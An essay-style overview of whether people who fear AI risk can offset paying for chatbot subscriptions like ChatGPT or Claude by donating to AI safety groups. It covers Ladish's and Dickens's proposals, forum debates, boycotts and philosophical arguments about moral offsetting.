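# Offsetting AI subscription spending with donations to AI safety work

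## What it means to offset an AI subscription

A subscription offset is a donation to AI safety work meant to cancel the harm the donor attributes to paying for an AI subscription. AI safety work covers technical research, policy work and advocacy that aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The name comes from carbon offsets, which travellers buy to make up for the emissions of a flight. The practice appeals to a fairly narrow group of people who think that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building something dangerous but find the products too useful to give up.

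The best-known case is *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023), published on 16 March 2023 by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on AI risk professionally. He expected to spend $480 over two years on ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version of OpenAI's chatbot, and planned to give $240 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and $240 to GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI. His offset ratio, the dollars donated for each dollar spent on the model, was therefore 1:1. He did not calculate this ratio. When a reader asked about it, he said 1:1 was a decent Schelling point, a figure people can converge on without having to argue for it.

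### The supposed chain of harm

Twenty dollars a month hurts nobody directly. The harm that Ladish had in mind comes at the far end of a chain of causes, which the blogger and AI safety donor Michael Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, lays out most plainly (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). In outline it runs like this:

1. A subscriber pays a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models, and the company's revenue rises.
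2. Investors value a company with more revenue more highly, so it can raise more capital.
3. The company spends part of that capital on larger and more capable models, and builds them sooner than it otherwise would.
4. More powerful AI arrives earlier, an effect known as acceleration, and researchers and governments have less time to learn how to make it safe.
5. With less time, the chance grows that somebody builds a system far more capable than people whose aims its makers did not intend, and that it kills everyone.

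Every step is in dispute. Commenters on *Boycott OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, discussed whether a subscription even helps the company's finances. One had heard that OpenAI sometimes loses money on answering queries, and another replied that the company would not answer them unless it gained in some other way. Dickens sees a case that revenue affects how much capital a company can raise "hardly at all", because investors pay for products they expect in the future, and a case that it does so "a lot", because AI companies raise money at high multiples of their current revenue.

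Giving AI companies more money might even reduce the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ladish's post suggested that steady income from products could free OpenAI from the short-term pressure of venture funding and make it a little less reckless, though he doubted that this income could compete with venture money. Dickens raises a related possibility about Anthropic, whose model Claude he pays for: if it is the least unsafe developer, speeding it up might improve everyone's chances. He thinks this is probably false but is not confident. The harm to be offset also depends on how likely catastrophe is, so someone who puts that chance near zero has almost nothing to offset.

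Using an AI product may also cause harm even when the user pays nothing. TheoC, a commenter on Ladish's post, pointed out that merely using ChatGPT gives its developers real-world training data and encourages investment in further research. If that is right, people on the free version also contribute to the harm, and an offset based on dollars spent misses part of it.

### Where the money goes

Ladish chose MIRI for its record of drawing attention to existential risk and pressing AI companies to act less recklessly, and GovAI because its work on regulation might buy time. Other donors name the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects in the field. Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* concentrates on policy and advocacy. One such group, PauseAI US (*Donate to help pause AI*), builds a grassroots movement and lobbies lawmakers for an international pause on dangerous frontier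 AI development. Its international counterpart, PauseAI, reported in 2026 that within six months it had run a campaign across 12 national groups, held a conference at the European Parliament and brought 300 people to a protest in London. It said its money would last until October of that year.

Technical researchers try to get more safety work done in the time that remains, while campaigners for a pause try to extend that time. A donor who believes a subscription does harm by shortening it has some reason to prefer the campaigners, although their success is probably harder to predict.

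### What an offset might cancel

The philosopher Thomas Foerster gives a careful account of the idea behind offsetting in *Moral Offsetting* (2019). In his example, Jeff estimates that a year of eating meat harms animals as much as a $200 donation to animal charities would help them. Jeff would rather eat meat and donate than do neither, so he eats meat and gives $200 more than he otherwise would. Foerster distinguishes two things the donation might cancel.

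One thing a donation might offset is the wrongness of paying for the subscription. A good act offsets the wrongness of a bad act if and only if doing the bad act alone is wrong but doing both is permissible. For example, someone who claims that a $20 gift to MIRI offsets the wrongness of a $20 payment to OpenAI accepts that the payment alone would be wrong, but holds that a person who also makes the gift does nothing wrong by paying.

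The gift might instead cancel the blame. A gift G offsets the blameworthiness of a payment B if and only if doing B alone would make you a morally worse person than doing neither, while doing both would not. A subscriber could then act wrongly every month and still be no worse a person at the end of the year than someone who neither subscribed nor gave. Foerster observes that wrongness offsetting brings blameworthiness offsetting with it, since a permissible act does not make anyone a worse person, but the reverse does not follow. Both definitions also have a partial form, in which a gift makes the payment less wrong, or the payer less bad, without fully offsetting either.

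Ladish's donation fits these definitions awkwardly. He advised people who worry about AI to keep paying for the tools even if they never offset, and said he would not think less of them for it. But if paying is permissible without a donation, the donation has no wrong to remove. His donation works more as an acknowledgement that he is adding to a shared problem, and as a signal to others who care about it. Some critics of subscription offsets object to a claim about permissibility that he did not make.

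Foerster adds three conditions, because the bare definitions let in cases that nobody would describe as offsetting.

The harm condition requires that B still does harm when the person also does G. Leaving a child at soccer practice would be wrong if the parent never came back, but driving the child home does not "offset" anything, because a child who gets home has suffered no harm. Foerster counts an event as harmful when it leaves someone worse off overall than they would otherwise have been. A $20 subscription meets the condition if it still leaves someone worse off after the gift to MIRI has taken effect. If the gift instead removed all of the extra danger for everyone exposed to it, the payment and the gift together would harm no one, and the case would look more like the trip to soccer practice than like Jeff's dinner.

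The avoidability condition requires that the person could do G without doing B. Foerster contrasts this with a case in which a man blocks the only path to five people in need of rescue, and you have to step on his foot to reach them. Most subscribers are not in that position, since anyone can send MIRI $20 without also sending OpenAI $20. But a safety researcher who cannot do the work nearly as well without the model may be. Her research may justify the subscription as the rescue justifies stepping on the man's foot, and she would not need the idea of offsetting. TheoC, who otherwise thought paying was likely to be very harmful, made an exception for people who use ChatGPT directly to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

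The motivation condition requires that the person does G for the sake of offsetting B. Dickens had donated a lot to AI safety in the previous year, but none of it specifically to offset his Claude subscription, so none of it counts as offsetting on Foerster's definition. The $240 a year that he then decided to add does count, and he would not have donated it without the wish to offset.

Foerster lists restrictions that a defender of offsetting might want to add, and each would change what a subscriber has to give to offset a payment. If the gift must resemble the harm in subject matter, a donation for malaria nets cannot offset a ChatGPT subscription. If the consequences of the gift must be at least as good as the consequences of not paying, somebody has to estimate both. If the moral reason to give must be at least as strong as the moral reason not to pay, and harming people is worse than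 failing to help them, then a gift whose effects exactly balance those of the payment may still be too small. If only a gift beyond the call of duty counts, a person who already had a duty to support AI safety cannot count the money they owed under that duty as an offset.

### How the proposal developed

People were arguing about offsets long before AI subscriptions existed. Foerster's reading list on the subject includes George Monbiot's 2006 comparison of carbon offsets to the sale of indulgences, and blog posts from 2014 and 2015, several of them about meat and dairy.

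Offsetting reached AI subscriptions when GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just become available through ChatGPT Plus. In *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, the LessWrong user nem asked whether it was indefensible to pay for the model and send an equal amount to MIRI each month. He did not want to be "a raindrop in a dangerous flood", but he found GPT-4 useful and was thinking of moving into AI safety work. He proposed treating the price as $40 a month, with half going to safety research, and wondered whether to promote the idea to others with the same worry. Ladish's post of March 2023 used the same ratio and the same first recipient, MIRI, and drew a longer debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

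Opinion shifted in May 2024, after several people with safety concerns left OpenAI and the company dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. On 20 May, in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, adekcz (2024) wrote on the same forum that the line had been crossed. In *Boycott OpenAI* (18 June 2024), Bayesian Investor objected to OpenAI's threats to take back the equity of departing employees who would not sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying about important topics. He did not expect lost subscriptions to influence the company much, but he hoped to discourage good researchers from joining it. He was comfortable paying Anthropic for Claude. A LessWrong commenter replied that one could offset a ChatGPT subscription for less than $1 a month, a belief he said he held strongly but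 would not justify there.

On 4 October 2025, Dickens tried to estimate how much a subscriber would need to donate to offset an AI subscription. His rough model gave an average of 87 cents in donations per dollar spent on the subscription, with a median of 6 cents. He rounded the average up to 1:1 for his own use of Claude, but remained undecided about whether offsetting makes sense.

In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, Watts says he would like an AI safety organisation to run an openly available model and charge for access, so that his subscription money would fund work he approves of. In reply, a commenter suggested that AI companies add a checkbox letting customers direct all their subscription revenue to safety research. He also thought that donating $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription, a 1:24 ratio of donation to spending, though he said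 he had not really thought about it.

By 2026 refusing to subscribe had become a mass campaign, though mostly for reasons other than AI acceleration. In late February a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* reported that more than 1.2 million people had joined the QuitGPT boycott. The Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* urges readers to cancel because of a large political donation to Donald Trump by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the US immigration agency ICE's use of a ChatGPT-powered tool, and a $125 million lobbying effort against state regulation of AI. These objections concern one company's conduct, so a customer can address them by switching to a competitor. Switching doesn't address the concern about acceleration, because competitors at the frontier also spend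 their revenue on more powerful models, which is why Dickens offsets spending on Claude.

### Offsets for electricity, water and carbon

Other products sell offsets for the physical resources that AI consumes. *The Future of AI Should Protect Our Planet* (Cox, 2026) describes Offset AI, a browser extension that estimates the carbon emissions and water use of a person's prompts, adds them up each month and offers projects to fund in return. *This browser plugin lets you track your AI 'water footprint'* (TechRadar, 2026) covers Bottle it Back, a similar tool for water that lets users give water back to communities in need. Greenfleet's *AI ImpactCover* restores native forest in Australia. *Company wants to do the carbon footprint offset thing* (jakehandy) relays the sales pitch of a start-up called Token Offset, which assumes 0.6 grams of carbon dioxide and 3 millilitres of water per 1,000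 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Token Offset would charge a regular user about $2.50 a month.

These schemes have little in common with a subscription offset except the word "offset". They charge for use, whereas a subscription offset is based on spending. Someone who pays $20 a month and never opens the chatbot would owe Token Offset almost nothing but would owe a full offset on Ladish's reckoning. A heavy user of a free version would owe Token Offset for that use, but little or nothing on Ladish's reckoning. The environmental schemes also have a physical unit. A project can in principle remove as much carbon dioxide as a data centre caused, while nobody has a comparable unit for a slightly earlier arrival of dangerous AI. Environmental projects such as forest restoration also do not make an AI catastrophe less likely.

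### Three positions

People who take seriously the idea that AI subscriptions contribute to harm disagree about what subscribers should do. Ladish and Dickens pay for the model and donate to offset the harm. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who argued with TheoC under Ladish's post, would forget about the subscription and put time and money wherever they reduce the risk most. A third position is that donating cannot justify a payment that wrongly helps endanger people, so anyone who believes in the danger should stop paying.

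## The case for paying and donating

Ladish compares offsetting with what people usually do, which is to pay for the tool without thinking further about it. His plan looks better by that comparison, because OpenAI gets the same $480 either way and safety work gets another $480. Someone who cancelled and still donated the $480 would fund safety work without paying OpenAI, so the comparison supports offsetting only for people who wouldn't do that. Ladish seems to think most people wouldn't.

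He also thinks a lot of harm comes from people failing to notice how their actions affect others, and from common incentives that push them to behave worse. The effects of an AI subscription are easy to overlook. He says $20 a month is not much to a company that spends hundreds of millions on new models, "but it is something". Paying a second time for the same tool regularly reminds a subscriber of what the first payment might be doing. One reader, Akash Kulgod, had already been wondering whether it was ethical to have a subscription, and was glad to find somebody else working through the question.

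### The coordination argument

His third reason is that offsets can help people coordinate on a commons problem, where each person's contribution is tiny but the total does real damage. A public commitment to offset is a costly signal, which other people can believe because it costs money. He compares it to vegetarianism, which may not be the most effective way for one person to help animals but shows others that somebody takes the issue seriously. He copied his post to LessWrong because he most wanted to reach its readers.

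The 1:1 ratio suits this purpose because it is easy to remember and two people can adopt it without first agreeing on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Ladish thought any offset was better than none and doubted that rough calculations of harm would help much in setting a figure, though he invited arguments that they would. But the ratio isn't based on the size of the harm. If offsetting the harm takes only a few cents per dollar spent, the extra money is harmless and even strengthens the signal. If it takes $10, a subscriber may believe he has offset the harm when he has covered only a tenth of it.

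For the signal to work, other people have to see it. A vegetarian's choice is visible at shared meals, and someone who refuses to use ChatGPT can explain why when a friend recommends it. A subscriber who offsets looks like any other customer to her friends and to OpenAI. To send the signal, she would have to publish what she pays, what she gives and to whom, and say that she would not have made the gift otherwise. Receipts can prove the payments, but nobody can check whether she would have given anyway. Her claim that she wouldn't have is also hardest to believe from the people most likely to offset, since many of them already give to AI safety.

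Unlike coordinated restraint, coordinated offsetting would leave AI companies' revenue unchanged, or perhaps raise it if the practice persuaded worried people to keep paying. The gain would come from larger budgets for safety organisations, so it is possible to estimate how many people would have to join. Dickens assumes that the AI safety community spends between $30 million and $100 million a year. On those figures, it would take roughly 1,250 to 4,200 people giving $240 a year each to raise the total by 1%, and 125,000 to 420,000 to double it. At the same rate, the 1.2 million people reported to have joined the QuitGPT boycott would give $288 million a year, but they signed up to stop paying.

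One person's example probably reaches far fewer. Neel Nanda, arguing with TheoC about such personal commitments, doubted that the average person would persuade more than about five others. Even five would add only $1,200 a year. Nobody who replied to Ladish on either forum announced a matching commitment. Dickens started offsetting two and a half years later, but he does not mention Ladish as an influence.

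As of October 2026, there seems to be no organised pledge to offset AI subscriptions, no public register of people who do so, and no fund to receive the money. The closest proposal is the "AI Safety Pledge" that Brinkman suggested in *Luc Brinkman's Shortform*. People moving into the field would promise either to spend the coming years of their careers on AI safety or to donate 10% of their income to it, and they could take their contributions back if they later returned to safety work. The pledge would depend on a person's career, not on whether they pay for a chatbot. Brinkman called it a very early idea and was not convinced that it was desirable. One reader disliked the idea of binding one's future self but liked the idea of a list of people committed to making AI go well, with a check every six or twelve months on whether they still were.

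Organised offsets exist for AI's environmental footprint. Users of Offset AI, for example, pay for climate projects supplied by ClimeCo (2025). Somebody could presumably build a similar browser extension that sends money to AI safety work. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's boycott post said a serious campaign against OpenAI would need a well-known leader, a plan for recruitment and media, specific grievances and a time limit. Most of that would apply to an offset campaign too, and nobody seems to have tried one. The coordination argument is therefore about what offsets could do, with almost no evidence that they have done it.

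### Keeping useful tools

Ladish thought it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people who worry about AI stopped using it. After using ChatGPT and Claude for a few months, he found them very useful for research and for understanding AI systems. He thought that if worried people abstained while everyone else kept using AI, they would fall behind, including in alignment and policy work, where he most wanted them to do well. MathiasKB, who wanted more people to build AI into their daily work, expected the benefits to exceed the price of an offset. Others have added that people who earn more by using AI can donate far more than the subscription costs.

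The argument is strongest for someone whose work bears on AI risk and weakest for someone who uses the chatbot for entertainment. It supports only paying for the subscription, because a safety researcher who needs the model has a good reason to buy it whether or not she donates. The donation needs a separate argument.

### The funding gap

One argument for paying and donating starts from the fact that people spend far more on building AI than on making it safe. In the 2024 debate over cancelling and boycotting ChatGPT, several people who thought cancelling was a mistake concluded that a small donation to safety work should more than offset a subscription. The commenter on Bayesian Investor's post who put the cost of an offset below $1 a month said he would happily press a button that gave the Long-Term Future Fund $1 and OpenAI $20.

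Dickens expected frontier AI companies to spend $66 billion in 2026, 660 to 2,200 times his estimate of safety spending. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), so his estimate for the industry now looks low.

In percentage terms, a $20 gift therefore increases the safety budget 660 to 2,200 times as much as a $20 subscription increases the companies' budget. To conclude that the gift more than cancels the payment, one also has to assume that equal percentage increases in the two budgets have roughly equal and opposite effects on the risk. That is plausible if the first dollars in a neglected field do the most good, but less plausible if safety work is short of something that money can't quickly buy. TheoC thought the field lacked ideas, talent and infrastructure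 much more than funding.

How much a donation helps probably differs between organisations. MIRI staff told Ladish that they were not heavily constrained by funding, though they could use more. He guessed that GovAI was in a similar position, but GovAI's Ben Garfinkel corrected him in the comments, saying that it was short of money and had not yet secured enough to keep operating at its current level for the next couple of years. On this evidence, the half of Ladish's gift that went to GovAI probably did more than the half that went to MIRI.

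Large donors complicate the argument. Another participant in the 2024 debate pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) already funded a lot of AI safety work, leaving small donors to fund projects that didn't meet its standards. Much more money may be coming. Founders of AI companies are promising to give away several hundred billion dollars, according to the Slovenian newspaper article *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* in Delo, and all seven of Anthropic's co-founders pledged 80% of their wealth in January 2026. The article also discusses the possibility that the cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as charities use up the cheapest opportunities.

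The same could happen to AI safety if enough of this money reaches it, and a $20 gift would then achieve less than it does now. It is unclear how much will. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to a shareholder vote. The National describes the fund's focus as the labour market, with $200 million to study it.

### Moral efficiency

Foerster offers a more general reason to want offsets. He defines the moral efficiency of an act as the strength of the moral reason to do it divided by the well-being or effort the person gives up. Everyone has a point beyond which they will not sacrifice more for morality. If a person can get the same moral result with less sacrifice, she can do more good before she reaches that point. He compares this to a bodybuilder who finds a routine that achieves in four hours what used to take eight, and who can then go home early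 or keep training and get stronger.

Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a tool that is worth $200 a month to her, and gives $20 a month to AI safety work. Her options look like this:

| What she does | Her monthly gain | AI company receives | Safety work receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels, gives nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pays, gives nothing | $180 | $20 | $0 |
| Pays, gives $20 | $160 | $20 | $20 |
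| Pays, gives $180 | $0 | $20 | $180 |
| Cancels, gives $20 | −$20 | $0 | $20 |

Cancelling would leave the subscriber $180 a month worse off, while the gift costs her $20. If the moral reasons for the two are equally strong, the gift is nine times as efficient. If she cares enough to cancel, she is willing to lose $180 a month, so she could instead keep the tool, donate the full $180 and be as well off as if she had cancelled. That would be better for the world if $180 of safety work prevents more harm than a $20 subscription causes, meaning that offsetting the harm takes less than $9 in donations per $1 of subscription. A defender of offsetting who accepts this argument has a reason to donate much more than the subscription price.

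The result depends on how much the tool is worth to her. If it were worth only $30 a month, she would do better to cancel, because the subscription and the offset together cost $40. One participant in the 2024 debate proposed this as a general test, arguing that a tool whose benefit does not cover the subscription plus the offset is probably not worth the harm either.

Foerster notes that this argument works only if offsetting is possible and fairly cheap. If a gift cannot make up for a wrong, the gain in efficiency is mostly an illusion, because the user has done something wrong and, separately, something good. He allows that a person whose attempt to offset fails might still do better overall if she puts the effort she saved into other good acts. But nothing obliges her to do that, and the user in the example could keep her $160.

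### Moral triage

His alternative, which he calls moral triage, does not depend on offsetting being possible. He imagines waking up to find that he is failing to do seventeen things morality requires, and knowing that he will reach his breaking point before he has done them all. Suppose duty A is slightly more important than B or C but would take all the effort he is willing to make, while B and C together would take less. Ranking the duties by importance would lead him to do only A, whereas ranking them by moral efficiency would lead him to do B and C, which together matter much more.

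The user in the example would put the $20 gift near the top of her list and cancelling the subscription further down, so she might never cancel. Foerster does not think this would make the payment permissible if paying is wrong, or that it would leave her as good a person as if she had cancelled. She would only be choosing which of her duties to carry out first. Cancelling would come before the gift if her moral reason to stop paying were more than nine times as strong as her reason to give $20, because it would then be the more efficient act.

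Foerster argues that a person who triages her duties plans for the likelihood that she will fail, which is different from planning to fail. She is answering a possible objection that triage is wrong because it means planning to leave some duties undone. If the person is willing to do more than she expected, she continues down the list. Someone who can meet all her obligations doesn't need to triage them, but she can still use the method to choose among good acts that go beyond duty. Foerster's real-life example is people in the effective altruism movement who decide to give more money before they consider donating a kidney.

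Ladish can defend his practice by appealing to triage, without claiming that a donation excuses a payment. But triage is not a reason to match the donation to the subscription in size or subject. A user who ranks every good act by efficiency might give $180 instead of $20, spend an hour writing to a legislator, or fund malaria nets. If she would do the same without a ChatGPT subscription, she has no reason to call any of it an offset.

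## The case for ignoring the subscription and giving where money does most good

Neel Nanda thinks subscribers should ignore the $20 they pay because it is so small. Replying under Ladish's post, he said TheoC's claim that paying for ChatGPT is "very harmful in expectation" was unreasonably strong. He divided the harm ChatGPT does by its several million users, allowed for the share that falls to OpenAI and Microsoft, and concluded that the good Ladish does in his job vastly outweighs what is left.

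TheoC answered that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one subscription raises the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a trillion. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 0.008 expected deaths. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, the philosophers John, Askell and Wilkinson estimate that one passenger's return flight from London to Bangkok causes 0.0009 expected deaths, about a ninth as many, and they think a flight like that needs a justification.

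Nanda accepted the principle but said that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect his comparison. If a catastrophe would do harm C, a subscription that raises its probability by s does expected harm sC, and work that lowers its probability by w does expected good wC. The ratio of harm to good is s/w, whatever C is. If the subscription adds one in a trillion to the risk and a year's work removes one in a billion, the work matters a thousand times as much whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or everybody. Someone who doesn't work on AI can make the same comparison with donations, and Nanda guessed that gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund would still matter far more than the subscription.

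This reasoning ranks the two acts, but Ladish can do his job and also cancel. Whether he should keep paying depends on how the harm compares with what the tool is worth to him, and C does affect that comparison. The harm grows with the number of people a catastrophe would kill, while the value of a chatbot used for fun stays the same. So TheoC's objection still holds against casual users, even if Nanda is right about what matters most.

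Nanda's conclusion that people should ignore the subscription also depends on attention being scarce. He says that tracking minor harms causes more stress than it is worth and leads people to spend their time and mental energy badly. He suspects that many who worry about such harms mainly want to be good people and come up with the argument about outcomes afterwards, though he admits that this suspicion isn't an argument. When TheoC pointed out that Nanda's reasoning would also excuse flying and eating meat, he agreed and said that, by their own standards, fewer effective altruists should be vegan.

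Peter Hartree doubted that Ladish's careful thought about the donation had been worthwhile. If Ladish's time is worth $500 an hour, the $480 donation is worth less than an hour of it. David Reinstein replied that Ladish was also thinking it through for his readers, and that if his time is so valuable, that may be because his insight is valuable, including on this question. That seems a fair answer, since a reader can copy the 1:1 ratio and set up a monthly payment in a few minutes.

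Critics of the 2024 boycott proposed alternatives that don't depend on what a person pays for a chatbot. One commenter on Bayesian Investor's post thought that anybody considering a boycott should instead give $100 to Zach Stein-Perlman, who had argued against boycotting in the same thread, because this would do much more to slow OpenAI down. Another recommended writing to politicians in support of AI regulation such as SB 1047, a California bill then under debate.

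### Choosing the charity

The other argument against offsets is that people should give the money they set aside for doing good where it does the most good, regardless of which harms they have contributed to. Ladish calls this objection decently good, though it did not change his mind. Claire Zabel argues for it at length in *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA* (2016). EA stands for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.

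Zabel imagines buying milk from a badly treated cow. She could make up for it by helping that cow, or by giving to a charity for cows, a charity for all farmed animals, or whichever charity does the most good per dollar. People usually choose the broad cause, here farmed animals, but Zabel thinks stopping there is arbitrary. A ChatGPT subscriber could similarly fund efforts to slow OpenAI in particular, AI safety in general, work against any threat to human survival, or malaria nets. Zabel finds carbon offsets less arbitrary, because one molecule of carbon dioxide is much like another.

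Amanda Askell (2016) argues in *Can we offset immorality?* that if it is acceptable to harm one animal and help others because the world ends up better overall, it is unclear why those helped must resemble the one harmed. She imagines a $30 donation to a charity for humans that creates 50 units of expected well-being. Someone who justifies offsets by their results has no obvious reason to choose an animal charity that achieves less.

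On this view, a subscriber who believes malaria nets do more good than AI safety work leaves the world worse off by giving her $20 to AI safety than by giving it to nets. Zabel also dislikes the habit of mind, because donors who look for harms they caused will tend to overlook the large share of the world's suffering that nobody directly causes. They will also base their gifts on what they do, when they should consider what they can afford and what charities need. If donations matched subscription spending dollar for dollar, a student and a millionaire with the same $20-a-month subscription would each owe $240 a year.

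A commenter named Scott replied that offsetting does not compete with effective altruism. He had pledged 10% of his income to charity and thought he could do what he liked with the other 90%. In his example, if someone spends $5 of that 90% on offsetting meat, telling him to stop means animals lose $5 and he spends it on ice cream instead. Telling him to give the $5 to a better charity would be an improvement, but Scott asked why anyone would start with money that already does some good when people spend so much more on clothes and games.

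Zabel answered that she had started seeing effective altruists urge offsets on one another, which used the movement's attention as well as private money. Another reader thought the two hardly disagreed, because Scott was defending offsets paid for with money that would never have gone to charity, while Zabel was attacking the promotion of offsets as a way of doing the most good. The main question between them is where the money comes from. If a subscriber takes the $240 from money she had already set aside for charity, the donation displaces a gift that may have been better, but if she takes it from her holiday budget, the donation is a gain even if a better charity exists.

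Zabel conceded that offsetting is better than nothing. She thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that spreading the practice would have done more good than harm in a world without effective altruism, but she thought it was a big step back among effective altruists. Proposals to offset AI subscriptions have appeared mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, so they reach many of the people she was worried about.

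Effective altruists also use offsets to compare how much good different actions do. As one commenter on her essay described it, if a small gift to an animal charity does more good than becoming vegetarian, and another charity does more good still, then becoming vegetarian is only a small part of the good a person could do. The claim that less than $1 a month would offset ChatGPT can be used the same way. Another reader warned that people who reason this way can change their standard of evidence partway through. A donor might accept a speculative estimate that $1 of AI safety work offsets a $20 payment, then choose malaria nets because the evidence for them is more solid. If she insists on solid evidence, she doesn't know that $1 is enough to offset the payment. Carl Shulman commented that he had seen different people make each part of this argument, but had never seen one person make all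 of it.

### What consequentialist theories permit

Zabel's objection depends on the idea that outcomes are what matter. Consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, mostly support her view of offsets, but they differ from one another. The table uses a made-up case in which the tool is worth 3 units to the user, the payment does 10 units of harm to everyone else, and a gift costs the user 1 unit and does 12 units of good.

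| What the user does | Effect on her | Effect on everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays nor gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays, does not give | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| Pays and gives | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Gives, does not pay | −1 | +12 | +11 |

Maximising act consequentialism permits only what leads to the best result. In what Foerster calls its possibilist version, an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts that the person could perform. The subscriber could give without paying for the tool, for a total of 11, so paying is wrong whether or not she gives. If the tool were worth 15 to her, paying would be permissible even if she gave nothing.

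John and colleagues reach the same conclusion about nearly all offsets, because the offsetter could almost always make the gift without doing the harm. They note an exception for someone who can afford the gift only because of the harmful act, such as a business traveller whose trip earns the money. They think such cases are uncommon among people who fly, and they doubt that these count as offsetting, since the traveller is choosing the lesser evil. Such cases may be more common with AI subscriptions, which many people buy for work. A freelancer who earns an extra $500 a month with the tool and gives away $100 of it would find it harder to make the same gift after cancelling.

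The actualist version compares what would actually happen if the person did the act with what would happen if she didn't. Suppose the user knows that she will give if she pays and won't give if she cancels. Paying leads to 4 and cancelling to 0, so paying is permissible. If she would give either way, paying leads to 4 and cancelling to 11, so paying is wrong. By this test, Dickens may pay for Claude, provided the extra $240 a year depends on his subscription.

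John and colleagues think that actualism seldom helps offsetters. It works for a miser who cannot simply give now and knows that he will give later only if guilt drives him to it. Most people who book flights could easily donate without flying, and anyone about to buy a subscription can give $20 first. Foerster is less strict and asks only whether the buyer would give, but he notes that some philosophers count verdicts like this as a reason to reject actualism. It does seem odd that a person's stinginess could make a harmful payment permissible. The gift also doesn't have to go to AI safety, because under actualism a donation for malaria nets would also count if it did as much good.

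Satisficing theories require only that a person do enough good. Foerster distinguishes a local version, which applies to each act separately and so ignores the gift, from a global version, which applies to a whole life and can allow a gift to make up for a harm. But on the global version, a safety researcher may already have done enough through her work and not need to offset anything. John and colleagues object to any fixed threshold for a good enough outcome, because in a very good world it would permit terrible acts as long as the outcome stayed above the threshold. If the threshold depends on the person's options, offsetting usually fails again, because she could have donated without paying for the subscription.

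Rule consequentialists ask which rules would do the most good. If everybody complied, a rule of donating without subscribing would do more good than one that allows offsets. Foerster points out that if people accepted the rules but often broke them, a less demanding rule that allows offsets might do better because more people would keep it. He doesn't claim that it would do best, since other undemanding rules could also be easy to keep, perhaps including "Give a tenth of your income and forget about the subscription."

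### A trade with oneself

Few people try to maximise the good in everything they do, and Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) offers a description that suits most people better. Moral trade is trade made possible by differences between people's moral views. For example, a vegetarian might agree to give to the poor if a friend who already does so stops eating meat. Ord adds a borderline case in which one person trades with himself. Alex longs to fly from Boston to Paris but decides that he can't justify the emissions. A friend suggests that he fly and offset twice the carbon, which costs little. Both Alex and the climate end up better off than if he had stayed at home.

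Paying and giving has the same structure. In the table, it leaves both the user and everyone else 2 units better off than doing neither. Giving without paying is much better for everyone else but worse for her, so a person who weighs her own interests as well as morality might choose either. If she pays and gives, and values human welfare in general, her best choice is whichever charity does the most good.

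The trade works only if the subscriber would not have made the gift anyway, a condition that Ord calls counterfactual trust. He thinks it a big obstacle to moral trade, because people find it hard to know even what they would have done. The problem is smaller over short periods such as a year. Instead of promising an offset indefinitely, a subscriber might therefore do better to decide each year what she would give without the subscription and add the offset to that.

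### Signals and norms

Ladish answers the argument about best use with his point about costly signals, and John and colleagues give it some support. They argue that people responsible for a kind of harm have a duty to signal their opposition to it, because the signal discourages complacency and can be a first step towards organising against the practice. Helping people who face a similar harm sends that signal, but a gift to an unrelated charity probably doesn't. That would be a reason for a ChatGPT subscriber to prefer AI safety to malaria nets, although John and colleagues don't think the signal makes the original act permissible.

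Offsetting as a signal can also put people off. Hartree said that if someone told him they had done this, he would first think they had lost focus, and then be alarmed that they thought talking about ethical offsetting was a good idea. Reinstein's defence of the time Ladish spent doesn't address this. Ladish had said he would take such a commitment as a sign that the person cares about the risks from commercial incentives. Nobody has measured whether his reaction or Hartree's is more common.

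TheoC expected norms to multiply the effect of one person's choice. Nanda replied that people who reason this way tend to count the same convert twice. If one vegan persuades a second, who persuades a third, the first two have to share the credit for the third. He allowed that exponential growth might make the argument work, but he expected AI to change too quickly for a slow movement to matter. He also doubted that even a mass boycott would decide whether products like ChatGPT make money.

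The record of boycotts does not settle this. Bregman, a historian, says successful boycotts concentrate on a single target. A commenter in the thread *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* complained that his only example was the Montgomery bus boycott, and that he gave no evidence it was an important cause of the end of segregation. A reader of Ladish's post on LessWrong recalled the sporting and cultural boycotts of apartheid South Africa and thought that any effect they had came through leverage other than money. Even if boycotts spread norms, offsets may not, since other people rarely see them.

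### When AI safety is already the best cause

Many people who consider a subscription offset already think AI safety is the best use of their donations, so Zabel's complaint about money going to the wrong cause mostly doesn't apply to them. The remaining question is whether thinking about the subscription makes them give more. If a donor who already gives $5,000 a year to AI safety relabels $240 of it as an offset, nothing changes. If she raises her total to $5,240, the offset has done some good. Nanda's point that the $20 a month is a distraction also seems weaker if the donor didn't spend an evening working out the ratio.

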